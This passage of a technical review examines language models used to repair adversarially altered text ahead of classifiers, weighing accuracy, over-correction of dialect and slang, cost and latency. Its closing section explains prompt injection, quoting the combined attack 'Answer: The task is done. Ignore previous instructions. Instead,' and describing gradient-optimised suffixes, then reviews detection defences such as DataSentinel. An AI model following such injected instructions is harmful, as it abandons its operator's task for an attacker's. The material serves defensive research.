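which is exactly the figure given for the whole ensemble. The same calculation reproduces eleven of the twelve LLAMOS figures in the table. The undefended figures, in contrast, appear to come from real ensembles. The 75.23% for SST-2 and the 39.61% for QQP match the results that Xu and colleagues published when they introduced the attack.

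An attacker who can choose among nine edits for each sentence does at least as well as one who always uses the same edit, and usually better. If one edit fools the system on 10% of sentences and another fools it on a different 10%, an attacker with both succeeds on 20%. So an unknown part of the fall from 42.25% to 13.22% probably comes from measuring the second figure against a weaker attack. LLAMOS may still help a good deal, but less than the two figures suggest.

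The tests also look small. The accuracies on original sentences are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 sentences per dataset. Each sentence would then account for about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

LLAMOS's accuracy against the few-shot attack on SST-2 varied with the kind of edit. It was 96.9% when the attacker had put typos in up to two words, close to the 97.7% for the originals. It fell to 80.2% for synonym swaps, 58.8% for paraphrases and 49.9% for changes of sentence structure. One would expect this pattern, since fluent edits leave fewer clues than typos, and some of them may have changed the sentiment.

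LLAMOS worked less consistently with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On SST-2, it reduced the reported success rate from 66.77% to 21.18% for the ensemble attack, but only from 48.39% to 37.82% for the few-shot ensemble. As in Moraffah and colleagues' study, the reported clean accuracies don't include the effect of the corrector.

### A sad face and a hint

GPT-3.5 surprisingly failed to correct one crude attack. PromptAttack appended ":(" to "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", and the classifier labelled the sentence negative. GPT-3.5 returned the sentence with the ":(" still in place, although the guidance included a line about removing redundant symbols, and the label stayed negative.

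Lin and colleagues then added a follow-up message in which they told GPT-3.5 that the new sentence still contained harmful content from an attack, named the kind of content to look for, and asked for another version. This time GPT-3.5 removed the sad face, and the classifier labelled the sentence positive. Across the SST-2 sentences with characters added at the end, the follow-up raised accuracy from 89.1% to 97.7%, and from 66.4% to 92.2% for the few-shot version.

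The paper calls this in-context learning, a general term for a language model picking up a task from material in its prompt. Here, that material is a description of the attack. This hint doesn't reveal the label, but someone must have discovered what the attacker did in order to write it. That is realistic for a spam filter whose operators notice a new trick and update the prompt the same afternoon. But testing with the hint gives little evidence of how the system would handle a trick that nobody has noticed yet.

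Operators who know that the attack adds two stray characters at the end could also delete them with one line of code. Either approach must not delete symbols that matter. In an invented review such as "Saw it with my sister :(", the sad face is the only sign of what the writer thought. The message also states that the text still contains harmful content, which would be false for most ordinary reviews. The reported gains cover only attacked sentences, so they don't measure how often the hint would cause GPT-3.5 to remove something genuine.

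Lin and colleagues also let an attacking model alter the repaired sentences again, which brought accuracy back down.

### Inspect, rewrite, compare, judge

LLAMOS does everything in one request, apart from the occasional hint. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested a longer pipeline that Liu and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It divides the work into separate requests to the same language model:

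1. The model inspects the text, lists any words that look like deliberate noise, and gives a reason in one sentence.
2. It rewrites the text to correct those words while keeping the meaning and tone.
3. It compares the old version with the new one and picks the clearer.
4. It judges whether the text still contains abnormal expressions. If so, the cycle can start again.

The model then performs the classification task, and a last request checks that its answer is safe.

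Yang and colleagues ran the pipeline with three open models from 2023 on two benchmarks, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++. PromptRobust mostly alters the instruction to the classifier instead of the text being classified, for example by replacing "emotion" with "sentiment". AdvGLUE++ contains altered texts for several tasks, so it is closer to the problem of a manipulated input. The table gives accuracy in percent.

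| Model | PromptRobust, no defence | PromptRobust, pipeline | AdvGLUE++, no defence | AdvGLUE++, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 70.7 | 61.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 77.4 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.2 | 85.5 | 49.6 | 48.4 |

Accuracy fell in four of the six comparisons. The largest gain, five points for Mixtral on PromptRobust, came from a single kind of attack. When the attacker had reworded the whole instruction, the pipeline raised Mixtral's accuracy from 48.8% to 86.0%. Against the other four attacks, Mixtral's average accuracy fell from 88% to about 85%. On the sentiment part of AdvGLUE++, the pipeline lowered all three models' accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

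Yang and colleagues conclude that the two Llama models could not reliably identify and correct suspicious words. They note that Liu and colleagues had seen improvements with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the design might work with a stronger model. They also suspect that asking for output in a fixed machine-readable format distracted the models from the main task. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a similar requirement improved GPT-3.5's repairs. Whether a required format helps or hinders a model may depend on how easily the model can follow it.

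The design also has a weakness that a better model would not remove. The rewriting prompt tells the model to keep the meaning, but no later step tests whether it did. The comparison step picks the clearer sentence, and the judge is told to look at the expression and ignore the meaning. If the model rewrote "The film was t3rrific" as "The film was terrible", the new sentence would pass both checks, because it is clearer and contains no abnormal expression.

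Yang and colleagues noticed that models often gave sentences a more neutral or positive tone when the original was not explicitly negative, which notably affected the later classification. They also tested a simpler method, in-context rewriting, in which the model is given examples of the kind of text or alteration to expect and rewrites the input in one step. With this method, Mixtral's accuracy on PromptRobust fell from 80.2% to 69.2%.

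If the precision and recall figures for that test refer to positive sentiment and the test set was balanced, they imply that Mixtral labelled about 7% of negative sentences positive without rewriting and about 51% with it. The share of positive sentences labelled negative fell from 35% to 9%. A corrector that makes text sound slightly more positive would cause this shift in errors.

### ExplainableGuard and the planted "hate"

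*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer corrector, DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The system it protected was still GPT-3.5. The researchers prompt DeepSeek-Reasoner to inspect the text at four levels: characters, words, sentence structure, and meaning in context. It returns a verdict on whether the text is adversarial, a cleaned text and a short explanation, along with its full reasoning.

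The attack was again PromptAttack, which dates from 2023. Sultana and colleagues describe its methods as static, unlike newer attacks that adapt to each text. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Dataset | Ensemble, no defence | Ensemble, ExplainableGuard | Few-shot ensemble, no defence | Few-shot ensemble, ExplainableGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.00 | 40.89 | 75.23 | 48.61 |
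| RTE | 34.30 | 13.18 | 36.12 | 10.32 |
| QQP (sample) | 21.50 | 18.57 | 17.26 | 14.01 |
| IMDB | 38.71 | 30.11 | not tested | not tested |

The 2025 reasoning model did no better than GPT-3.5 did in LLAMOS. On the short film reviews of SST-2, the ensemble attack succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 24% in LLAMOS, and the other comparable figures are close. Guan and colleagues accept that LLAMOS reports stronger results in places. The comparison is unfair if the LLAMOS figures count only the best single edit, but 41% is still a large share of attacks to succeed against a capable model. Many of the attacked reviews may have contained nothing for the model to detect.

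The system's main appeal is its explanations. Two annotators rated 40 of them on five-point scales, along with explanations written without the step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, average clarity rose from 2.99 to 4.09 and average specificity from 3.02 to 3.92, but the explanations were less concise. At least one annotator was willing to trust the defence on similar inputs in 72.5% of cases with the reasoning, compared with 42.5% without it.

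All 40 cases were successful repairs, so the ratings measure how convincing the explanations are when the system is right. A mistaken repair could come with an equally clear explanation. The annotators saw the altered and cleaned texts but, as the paper describes the procedure, not the original.

Some explanations give the wrong reason for a correct repair. DeepSeek-Reasoner corrected "gurl" to "girl" in a sentence from an entailment task and explained the misspelling as a likely attempt to get past child safety filters. The attacker was trying to change the entailment label, and no such filter was involved. In a question about "long term gaol for 2017", the model correctly restored "goal" but called the two words homophones, although "gaol" sounds like "jail". A moderator who relied on these explanations would fix the right word but misunderstand what the attacker was doing.

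One IMDB review praises a sad and touching film, complains that the end "kind of ruined it", and finishes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." DeepSeek-Reasoner replaced "hate" with "love". Its explanation was that "hate" contradicted the positive context, so somebody had planted it to reverse the sentiment.

The model had no access to the original, but it could have inferred the correction from the sentence itself, which offers better evidence than the review's general tone. "Except for that" contrasts the rest of the film with the part the reviewer disliked, so the reader expects approval, and "I hate the movie" makes no sense there. "Love", "like" and "enjoyed" would all fit, and the choice between them hardly affects the label. Lin and colleagues' "charming and often affecting journey" contained no similar clue that "not" had been inserted.

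Still, a careless writer can also produce a contradiction, and the rarity of attacks matters here as it does for false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million reviews contain a sentence like this one. Attackers send 1% of them and change "love" to "hate" in a tenth of those, which makes 1,000 planted words. If one honest writer in a thousand makes the same slip, the other 990,000 reviews contain 990 slips. Replacing the word might be reasonable in both cases, since the careless writer presumably meant "love" too, but attributing it to an attack would be wrong about half the time. In Guan and colleagues' test, every text came from an attack program, so this mistake could not occur.

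The same reasoning is dangerous when the writer intends the contradiction. An honest reviewer might write "Great cast, beautiful photography, lovely music. I hated it." A corrector that replaces whatever clashes with most of the text would reverse the reviewer's opinion and give a clear, specific explanation for the change.

Guan and colleagues also compared the cleaned texts with the originals using BLEU, which scores overlap in words and word pairs from 0 to 1. Among successful defences, the average scores were between 0.81 and 0.89 for the short texts and 0.62 for IMDB's long reviews. Many of PromptAttack's edits change only a word or two, so an unrepaired text would often score highly too. The IMDB score suggests that the model sometimes rewrote much more than the attacker had changed.

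### Repair and disguised classification

In the "hate" example, the language model may have repaired a word that did not fit its sentence. Or it may have classified the review as favourable itself, then edited the text so that the classifier would give it the same label. Both methods give the same output here, but they fail in different circumstances.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a useful definition of ideal repair. This is the rule for restoring a single misspelt word, extended to a whole text. For a received text z and a possible original x, it becomes

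p(x | z) ∝ p(x) · p(z | x).

Here p(x), how likely people are to write x, replaces the context. The formula includes neither the label nor the classification task. For a service that is rarely attacked, it also favours leaving most texts unchanged, because the vast majority of texts the service receives are exactly what somebody wrote.

A disguised classifier works in two steps. Let a be the share of texts for which the language model guesses the right label, and let w be the share of its rewrites to which the classifier gives the label that the model intended. With two categories, and if w is the same for right and wrong guesses, the accuracy of the whole system is

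a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w).

The second term covers wrong guesses that the classifier happens to cancel out. With a = 0.90 and w = 0.85, accuracy is 0.765 + 0.015 = 78%. Asking the language model directly for the label would have given 90%. Whenever a is above one half, the system can't do better than a, so the rewriting and the classifier can only add errors. If the researchers supply the correct label, then a = 1 and accuracy equals w. Moraffah and colleagues' result on IMDB is best understood as an example of this case.

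To test whether a model repairs an altered review or writes a new one to fit the label it is given, a tester can submit the same review twice, stating once that the correct label is positive and once that it is negative. A model that repairs the text should return nearly the same review both times. The high success rates for counterfactuals suggest that many language models would instead write two different reviews.

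For a prompt without labels, such as the one in LLAMOS, the tester can remove the task description. A model can correct "t3rrific" without knowing that a sentiment classifier comes next. If accuracy falls sharply without the description, the model was probably using the description to choose an answer.

A tester can also examine the repaired text itself. If the original is available, the tester can count how many of the attacker's words the corrector restored, which is zero for "deception battalion massa". The tester can also run the repaired text through a second classifier with a different task. The rewritten item on consumer prices would still be classified as business news, but it would fail a test of whether energy costs had gone up or down.

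In Lin and colleagues' test on MNLI-mm, GPT-3.5 classified 66.4% of the original sentence pairs correctly, but 74.2% after an attacker had added stray characters and LLAMOS had rewritten the text. Repair alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because perfect restoration would have brought accuracy back only to about 66%. The gain amounts to ten more correct answers out of 128, so part of it could be chance, and the rewriting may have made some awkward sentences easier to understand. The corrector was also told that the task was entailment, so its rewrites may have shifted some pairs toward the label it would have chosen.

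Giving the language model similar texts as a reference could help it repair adversarial inputs. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) does this for a different problem, cleaning poisoned training data, but the idea might carry over. Its system retrieves the most similar texts from a collection known to be harmless, and the model consults them as it rewrites. A corrector for film reviews could use genuine reviews in the same way. These would have to be chosen carefully, because if an attack has made a positive review look negative, the search may return mostly negative reviews, and copying their tone would make the review actually negative.

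The factor p(x) also causes problems when one category is rare in ordinary text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a purifier that may turn a scrambled harmful request into a more benign one, because its training data contain few harmful requests. This side effect is welcome in a chatbot but would be a serious fault in front of a toxicity filter, because turning a disguised insult into a polite sentence removes what the filter was supposed to catch.

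## Effects on unmanipulated inputs, costs and the alternative of classifying directly

Most services receive far more ordinary texts than manipulated ones, so a corrector that slightly damages ordinary texts can cause more errors than it prevents. Under one plausible set of rates, rewriting only the flagged texts reduces total errors once about 1% of inputs are manipulated, but rewriting every text does so only above about 8%. A large language model also costs far more to run than the classifier it protects, and it can often classify the text directly.

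### How a corrector changes ordinary text

A corrector looks for wording that seems out of place, but people often write that way on purpose. The invented examples below show how a plausible correction can remove what the label depends on.

| Ordinary text | Possible rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "She be working late" (African American English) | "She is working late" | A habit becomes a single occasion |
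| "This album is sick" | "This album is unpleasant" | Praise becomes criticism |
| "Great, another three-hour delay" | "Great service despite a three-hour delay" | A sarcastic complaint becomes praise |
| "He called me a worthless idiot in class" | "He was impolite to me in class" | A report of abuse loses the abuse |
| "I neeeed this soooo much" | "I need this" | The emphasis disappears |

A topic classifier would probably give both versions the same label. A classifier for sentiment, toxicity or harassment might not.

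*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Turning such tweets into standard English might therefore prevent some from being wrongly flagged. But the same study found that telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive. Dialect helps a reader judge what the words mean, so a corrector that removes it can make a friendly remark read like an insult.

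Language models also tend to soften offensive text, which is a problem when they rewrite the input to a toxicity filter. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase sentences that ranged from polite to taboo, and the paraphrases were generally milder than the originals. A Llama model tended to label paraphrases of taboo sentences "formal or polite".

Softening a text without changing its sentiment is hard, even when that is the aim. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), Qwen-Max replaced toxic expressions with civil ones, and annotators checked the rewrites. Of the rewrites they kept, they accepted 482 unchanged and had to edit 1,085.

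### How much language models change

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Students who revised their own essays typically changed the share of each word class by less than 5%.

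One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America might not be ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was told to edit only the grammar, but it reversed the student's comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

In more general revisions, the models also used 37% to 54% more words with positive associations and 24% to 38% more with negative ones. This shift could mislead a sentiment classifier, though Abdulhai and colleagues did not test one. Their results probably overstate the damage a corrector would do, because in the main tests the models received an expert's comments on how to improve each essay.

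Some evidence suggests that such changes affect classifiers. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found that language-model paraphrases shifted the sentiment of texts about COVID-19, and suggested that this may be why a BERT-based detector misclassified some of them.

Models also edit error-free text. In *CLFEC* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 1.1 edits per 100 characters in Chinese professional writing that had no errors, more than the 0.72 that the most error-filled texts in the dataset needed. An agent-based version of the system reduced the rate on error-free text to 0.39.

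The risk depends heavily on the kind of edit. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports how many errors of each type a model corrected and a "false insertion rate". Judging by the published figures, this rate appears to be the share of the model's edits of that type that were unnecessary. Each cell below gives the percentage corrected, then the false insertion rate.

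| Kind of edit | GPT-4o | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling | 96.0 / 6.7 | 94.7 / 6.0 | 96.2 / 11.1 |
| Replacing a verb | 48.2 / 19.3 | 47.9 / 18.9 | 26.9 / 30.8 |
| Replacing a noun | 41.4 / 30.2 | 37.9 / 32.2 | 22.8 / 53.4 |
| Adding a missing adverb | 37.9 / 52.2 | 20.7 / 73.9 | 37.9 / 61.3 |

A corrector that fixes only spelling should therefore do much less damage than one that may change any word. Fixing only spelling is suited to character-level attacks, but undoing a synonym swap requires replacing nouns and verbs, which the models do badly.

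Warning the model in the prompt does not reliably prevent unwanted changes. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) gave language models an over-corrected and an under-corrected version of each sentence and told them to avoid both faults, but their corrections got worse. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that prompts to preserve the writer's voice stopped models from adding flourishes but were less effective at keeping contractions, first-person words and small function words.

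Two other methods look more promising. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) have one model produce several corrections and keep only the edits that appear in most of them. This needs no training, but the service has to pay for every version. *Encode Errors* (2026) selects worked examples that suit the errors in each sentence. For Romanian, where over-correction is a particular problem, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unnecessary edits from 1,603 to 1,153.

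### Clean accuracy in tests of defences

Clean accuracy measures how much these changes affect a particular classifier. Gupta and colleagues compared ATINTER with five other defences, and the table shows how each defence changed BERT's clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −4.0 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| SHIELD (retrained classifier) | −3.6 | −2.1 | −4.0 | −2.5 |
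| SAFER (random synonyms) | −3.1 | +1.3 | −5.5 | −3.7 |
| Sample Shielding (random deletion) | −15.6 | −8.0 | −42.1 | −4.1 |
| ADFAR (gated, retrained classifier) | −2.5 | −1.8 | −5.4 | −2.5 |
| ATINTER (learned rewriting) | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

ATINTER does the least harm on three of the four datasets, probably because its training included unaltered sentences that it had to return unchanged. But these datasets contain film reviews, news and entailment pairs, and none of the tasks depends on dialect or insults. Gupta and colleagues urge anyone who wants to use ATINTER for toxicity or hate speech to test it thoroughly on those tasks first.

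For general-purpose models, comparable figures are hard to find, since the studies of GPT-3.5 as a corrector give clean accuracy only without it.

Average accuracy can also hide damage to a small group of texts. A service could check for this by rewriting ordinary posts that are sarcastic, in dialect or full of slang, then comparing the classifier's labels before and after. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) uses a similar test. Language models rewrite scientific abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to full fluency improvement, and a classifier then predicts each author's native language.

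### When correction pays

Whether gated correction raises overall accuracy depends on six quantities:

- p, the share of inputs that are manipulated
- F, the detector's false alarm rate
- d, the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs that the detector flags
- T, the share of manipulated inputs that the detector catches
- r, accuracy on those inputs after repair
- b, accuracy on them without repair

Correction breaks even when the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs equals the accuracy gained on manipulated ones:

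(1 − p)·F·d = p·T·(r − b)

Solving for p gives

p = F·d / [F·d + T·(r − b)].

With the hypothetical values F = 0.10, d = 0.05, T = 0.8, r = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the loss per ordinary input is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the gain per manipulated input is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so p = 0.005 / 0.485, or about 1%.

Rewriting every input sets both F and T to 1. The loss per ordinary input rises to 0.05 and the gain per manipulated input to 0.6, so p = 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. The table shows the net change in correct labels per 10,000 inputs.

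| Share manipulated | Rewriting flagged inputs | Rewriting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −45 | −494 |
| 1% | −2 | −435 |
| 5% | +193 | −175 |
| 10% | +435 | +150 |
| 30% | +1,405 | +1,450 |

Rewriting every input is better than rewriting only those the detector flags when more than about 27% of inputs are manipulated. Below that, the attacks the detector misses do less harm than it prevents by leaving unmanipulated inputs alone.

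The easiest value to get wrong is d. Detectors flag texts that look unusual, and a corrector is especially likely to damage slang, dialect and odd phrasing. If d is 0.20 for flagged texts instead of 0.05, the break-even share rises from 1% to 4%. A tester therefore has to measure d on ordinary texts that the detector flags, because an average over all ordinary texts may be far too low.

The formula also weights every error equally, regardless of whom it affects. If the detector flags one group of writers four times as often as everyone else, that group bears about four times the loss, even when the service as a whole gains.

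ATINTER rewrites every input. Based on its measured results against TextFooler, rewriting breaks even when about 0.4% of inputs are manipulated on AG News, 2.2% on SST-2 and 3.9% on MNLI, all below the illustrative 7.7%. However, the 0.2-point loss on unmanipulated AG News inputs comes from two items in a test set of 1,000, so the true threshold for that dataset could easily be several times higher or close to zero.

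### Latency and price

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, which changes the classifier itself and needs no second model. Few users would notice the difference, but a large language model adds more delay and costs much more.

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured both for models used as classifiers. BERT ran on a small rented server without a graphics card, and the two large models ran through their providers' APIs at 22 January 2026 prices. The large models' prompts contained no worked examples.

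| Texts | Model | Accuracy (%) | Median delay (ms) | Price per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 93.4 | 480 | $25 |
| IMDB | GPT-4o | 96.1 | 345 | $843 |
| IMDB | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 1,313 | $1,175 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 94.5 | 147 | $8 |
| SST-2 | GPT-4o | 87.0 | 377 | $192 |
| SST-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8 | 1,394 | $327 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.4 | 197 | $10 |
| AG News | GPT-4o | 88.0 | 411 | $276 |
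| AG News | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 1,435 | about $440 |

A corrector costs more than these figures because it must return the whole text, while a classifier writes only a label of one to five tokens. Output tokens are also four to five times as expensive as input tokens. An IMDB review is roughly 270 of the 333 tokens that GPT-4o receives, so returning it adds about $2,700 per million reviews. The total is around $3,500, about four times the price of asking GPT-4o for the label and 140 times the price of running BERT.

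The delay also grows, because a language model writes one token at a time. Based on Claude's timings, each token after the first seems to take 13 to 18 milliseconds. A 300-token review would therefore add about four or five seconds, which is tolerable for email but too slow for live chat.

Gating lowers the cost because the corrector processes only the texts that the detector flags. With the illustrative rates above and 1% of inputs manipulated, the detector flags 10.7% of texts, and correcting those with GPT-4o would cost about $375 per million reviews.

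### Letting the language model classify

Asking GPT-4o for a label costs about a quarter as much as asking it for a corrected review, so the obvious alternative is to skip the correction and use GPT-4o's label. The model then also classifies the original text, including any signs of tampering that a corrector would remove.

*SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested direct classification on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam text messages. With a plain instruction and no examples, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate messages but missed 14.3% of spam. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters missed 1.6% of spam but flagged 52.6% of legitimate messages. Adding suitable examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 92.8% to 97.2%, while adding randomly chosen ones lowered it to 87.4%. Mixtral, an open model, reached the highest accuracy, 98.6%, after further training on labelled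 messages.

They then took 300 of the spam messages at random and altered them in nine ways. Six changes were visible, such as an added space, a swapped letter or a synonym. The other three used invisible characters, lookalike characters and text-direction controls. The table shows the percentage of messages that each model still labelled as spam.

| Model | Unaltered | Six visible changes | Invisible characters | Lookalikes | Reordered characters |
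|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 98.7–99.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 96.9 | 96.9–98.5 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek | 89.3 | 91.5–94.9 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| Mixtral, further trained | 98.7 | 98.9–100 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 |

Salman and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier study in which conventional spam classifiers lost more than 40 points under the same manipulations. The language models' advantage is probably real, but the test exaggerates it because the sample contained no legitimate messages. A program that called everything spam would have scored 100%. Llama 2's high scores mean little because it also flags half of all legitimate mail.

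GPT-4's 98.7% spam detection rate in the unaltered column also conflicts with the main test, where it caught 85.7%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so the two tests probably used different prompts or settings. The changes followed fixed rules, and the character-level versions altered at most one character per keyword, so the results show little about an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

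Many models caught more spam after the visible changes than before, probably because they treat a disguise as evidence of spam. Testing legitimate messages with the same typos would have shown whether the models also become more likely to flag those as spam.

In one prompt, Salman and colleagues told the models to identify slang and repair typing mistakes before choosing a label. This combines correction with classification, and the model can still use the original message when it decides. GPT-4 reached 97.6% with this prompt, slightly above its best result with examples alone, but DeepSeek fell from 95.1% to 93.5%. The prompt contained many other reasoning steps, so the effect of the typo repair alone is unknown.

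Language models also stayed more accurate as spam changed over time. Mixtral, trained on an old spam collection, correctly classified 90.4% of messages from 2020 to 2023, compared with 53% to 64% for five older kinds of classifier. Adding five recent spam messages to the prompt raised Mixtral's accuracy to about 96%.

### When a separate classifier still makes sense

Whether it is better to classify directly with GPT-4o depends on the task. On IMDB reviews, GPT-4o is more accurate than BERT even on unmanipulated text, so price is the main reason to keep BERT. On AG News, GPT-4o's accuracy is 6.4 points lower than BERT's. Even if no attack affected GPT-4o, while TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to about 17%, replacing BERT with GPT-4o would lower overall accuracy unless more than about 8% of the inputs were manipulated.

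Training on labelled examples matters most when an organisation applies its own rules. A platform may have a precise definition of harassment and thousands of past decisions that illustrate it, which a short prompt can't fully convey. A trained classifier also gives probabilities that its operators can calibrate and use, for example, to send every message with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 to a moderator. Valdes Gonzalez notes that many language-model APIs return only a label or a score that isn't comparable between versions.

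A classifier is also easier to audit. An organisation can store the exact version that made a decision, rerun it a year later and go back to an older version if an update causes problems. A rented language model may change without the customer's knowledge. Running a classifier also lets the organisation keep private messages on its own computers.

Putting a rented corrector in front of the classifier gives up much of this advantage. If the provider updates the corrector, the same message may reach the classifier in different words and get a different label. Operators would have to store every rewritten text to explain past decisions, and would also have to recalibrate the classifier's probabilities on rewritten text.

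Some inputs are also hard for language models to interpret. Salman and colleagues report errors with slang, jargon and mixed languages, and DeepSeek's results show that invisible characters can still cause problems. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that language models' hate-speech labels could change when the same sentence appeared in a different dialect. A classifier trained on suitable local examples may do better, but a corrector based on the same language model would probably misread these texts too.

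A service can also combine the two models without rewriting any text, by having the classifier label unflagged texts and a language model label those the detector flags. The break-even formula still applies, with r as the language model's accuracy on manipulated texts and d as the accuracy lost by using it on flagged ordinary ones. For IMDB reviews, d might be negative, because GPT-4o outperforms BERT on ordinary text. With the same illustrative rates, the GPT-4o calls would cost about $90 per million reviews, compared with $375 to have it rewrite the flagged texts.

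## Protecting chatbots, image classifiers and network monitors

A language model that summarises web pages or answers questions about documents may carry out an instruction contained in the text, a failure that isn't possible in an ordinary text classifier. Defences against this reject the text or delete the instruction, so they don't need to recover the original version of a changed word. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best defences reduced successful attacks to a few percent on most tasks. Simply asking GPT-4o to find and delete the instruction worked far less well in long documents. There is much less evidence that language models help protect image classifiers and network monitors.

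### Instructions hidden in data

A service built on a language model f typically sends it an instruction s, such as "Summarise this page", followed by data x from outside. The model receives both as one stream of text and should return the right answer, f(s, x) = y. In a prompt injection, an attacker who controls part of the data adds an instruction to it. The altered data x′ then make the model return the answer the attacker wants:

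f(s, x′) = y_attack

Most attacks put a separator in front of the new instruction so that the model is more likely to follow it. The strongest handwritten version, called the combined attack, uses a fake ending ("Answer: The task is done.") followed by "Ignore previous instructions. Instead,". In optimised attacks, a program uses the model's gradients to choose the separator or some extra tokens that make the attacker's answer more likely. The usual search method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), and the text it adds tends to look like gibberish.

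*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes injections from adversarial inputs. An adversarial input makes the model give the wrong answer on its own task, as in Olatunji and colleagues' tests, where lookalike characters confused language models that sort scientific papers. An injection usually gives the model a different task, so the text has to contain something that works as an instruction, and a detector can look for that.

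Injections are also easier to repair than word swaps because the original text usually remains intact around the injection, so deleting the right passage restores it exactly. A corrector can fail by leaving enough of the instruction for it to work or by deleting useful text. For injections, the attack success rate is the share of manipulated texts that make the protected model carry out the attacker's instruction.

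### Asking a model to find the instruction

The most direct defence is to ask a second language model whether the data contain an instruction that doesn't belong there. If they do, the second model identifies the passage, and the service deletes it before passing on the rest. PromptArmor, a 2025 system, works this way.

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B detected injected instructions without error in Sultana and colleagues' short texts, but weaker models can be useless at this. When Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, whether a text contained injected instructions, it wrongly answered yes for 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task.

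Even GPT-4o often misses instructions hidden in long documents. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *PISanitizer*, using their own version of PromptArmor because they found no public code. They hid instructions at random places in documents of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Across six tasks, the combined attack succeeded 24% to 75% of the time with GPT-4o as the guard, compared with 27% to 97% without it. Optimised attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time despite the guard. The guard caused no measurable loss on clean documents. PromptArmor's developers might have got better results with their own prompts, but a guard that finds so few of the instructions hidden in a long document offers little protection.

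### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Known-answer detection, an idea from 2022, tests what a text does to a model instead of asking the model for an opinion about it.

1. The service picks a random secret, such as "DGDSGHN".
2. It tells a detection model to repeat the secret once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the data.
3. If the secret appears in the output, the service treats the data as clean. If not, something in the data has probably diverted the model, and the service rejects them.

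In Liu and colleagues' example, the detection model repeats the secret when the data are a sentence about a film. When an attacker adds a request to label the sentiment of another sentence, the model answers "negative" instead.

This method depends on the detection model being easy to divert. To show this, Liu and colleagues tried using models trained to resist injections as detectors. Models trained with StruQ missed 99% of optimised attacks, and those trained with SecAlign missed 95%. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still made the same model carry out the attacker's task in normal use, so a model can ignore an instruction when working as a detector but follow it when doing its usual job.

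DataSentinel trains the detection model to be easier to divert. Let D be the detection model, k the secret, and ℓ a loss that grows as an output moves further from the desired one. Training alternates between two steps:

- A simulated attacker looks for altered data x′ that make ℓ(k, D(x′)) + ℓ(y_attack, f(s, x′)) small. Such data let D repeat the secret while the protected model f still obeys the attacker.
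- The trainer adjusts D to make ℓ(k, D(x)) − ℓ(k, D(x′)) small. D then repeats the secret for clean data x but fails to repeat it for x′.

To save time, the simulated attacker changes only the separator and uses the same one for every text. Three rounds on 500 news texts took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven tasks and nine kinds of attack, with 35,700 manipulated texts. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% on any task, and it missed at most 7% of injections. Without the special training, known-answer detection had false alarm rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of injections from one optimised attack. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds to do its own work.

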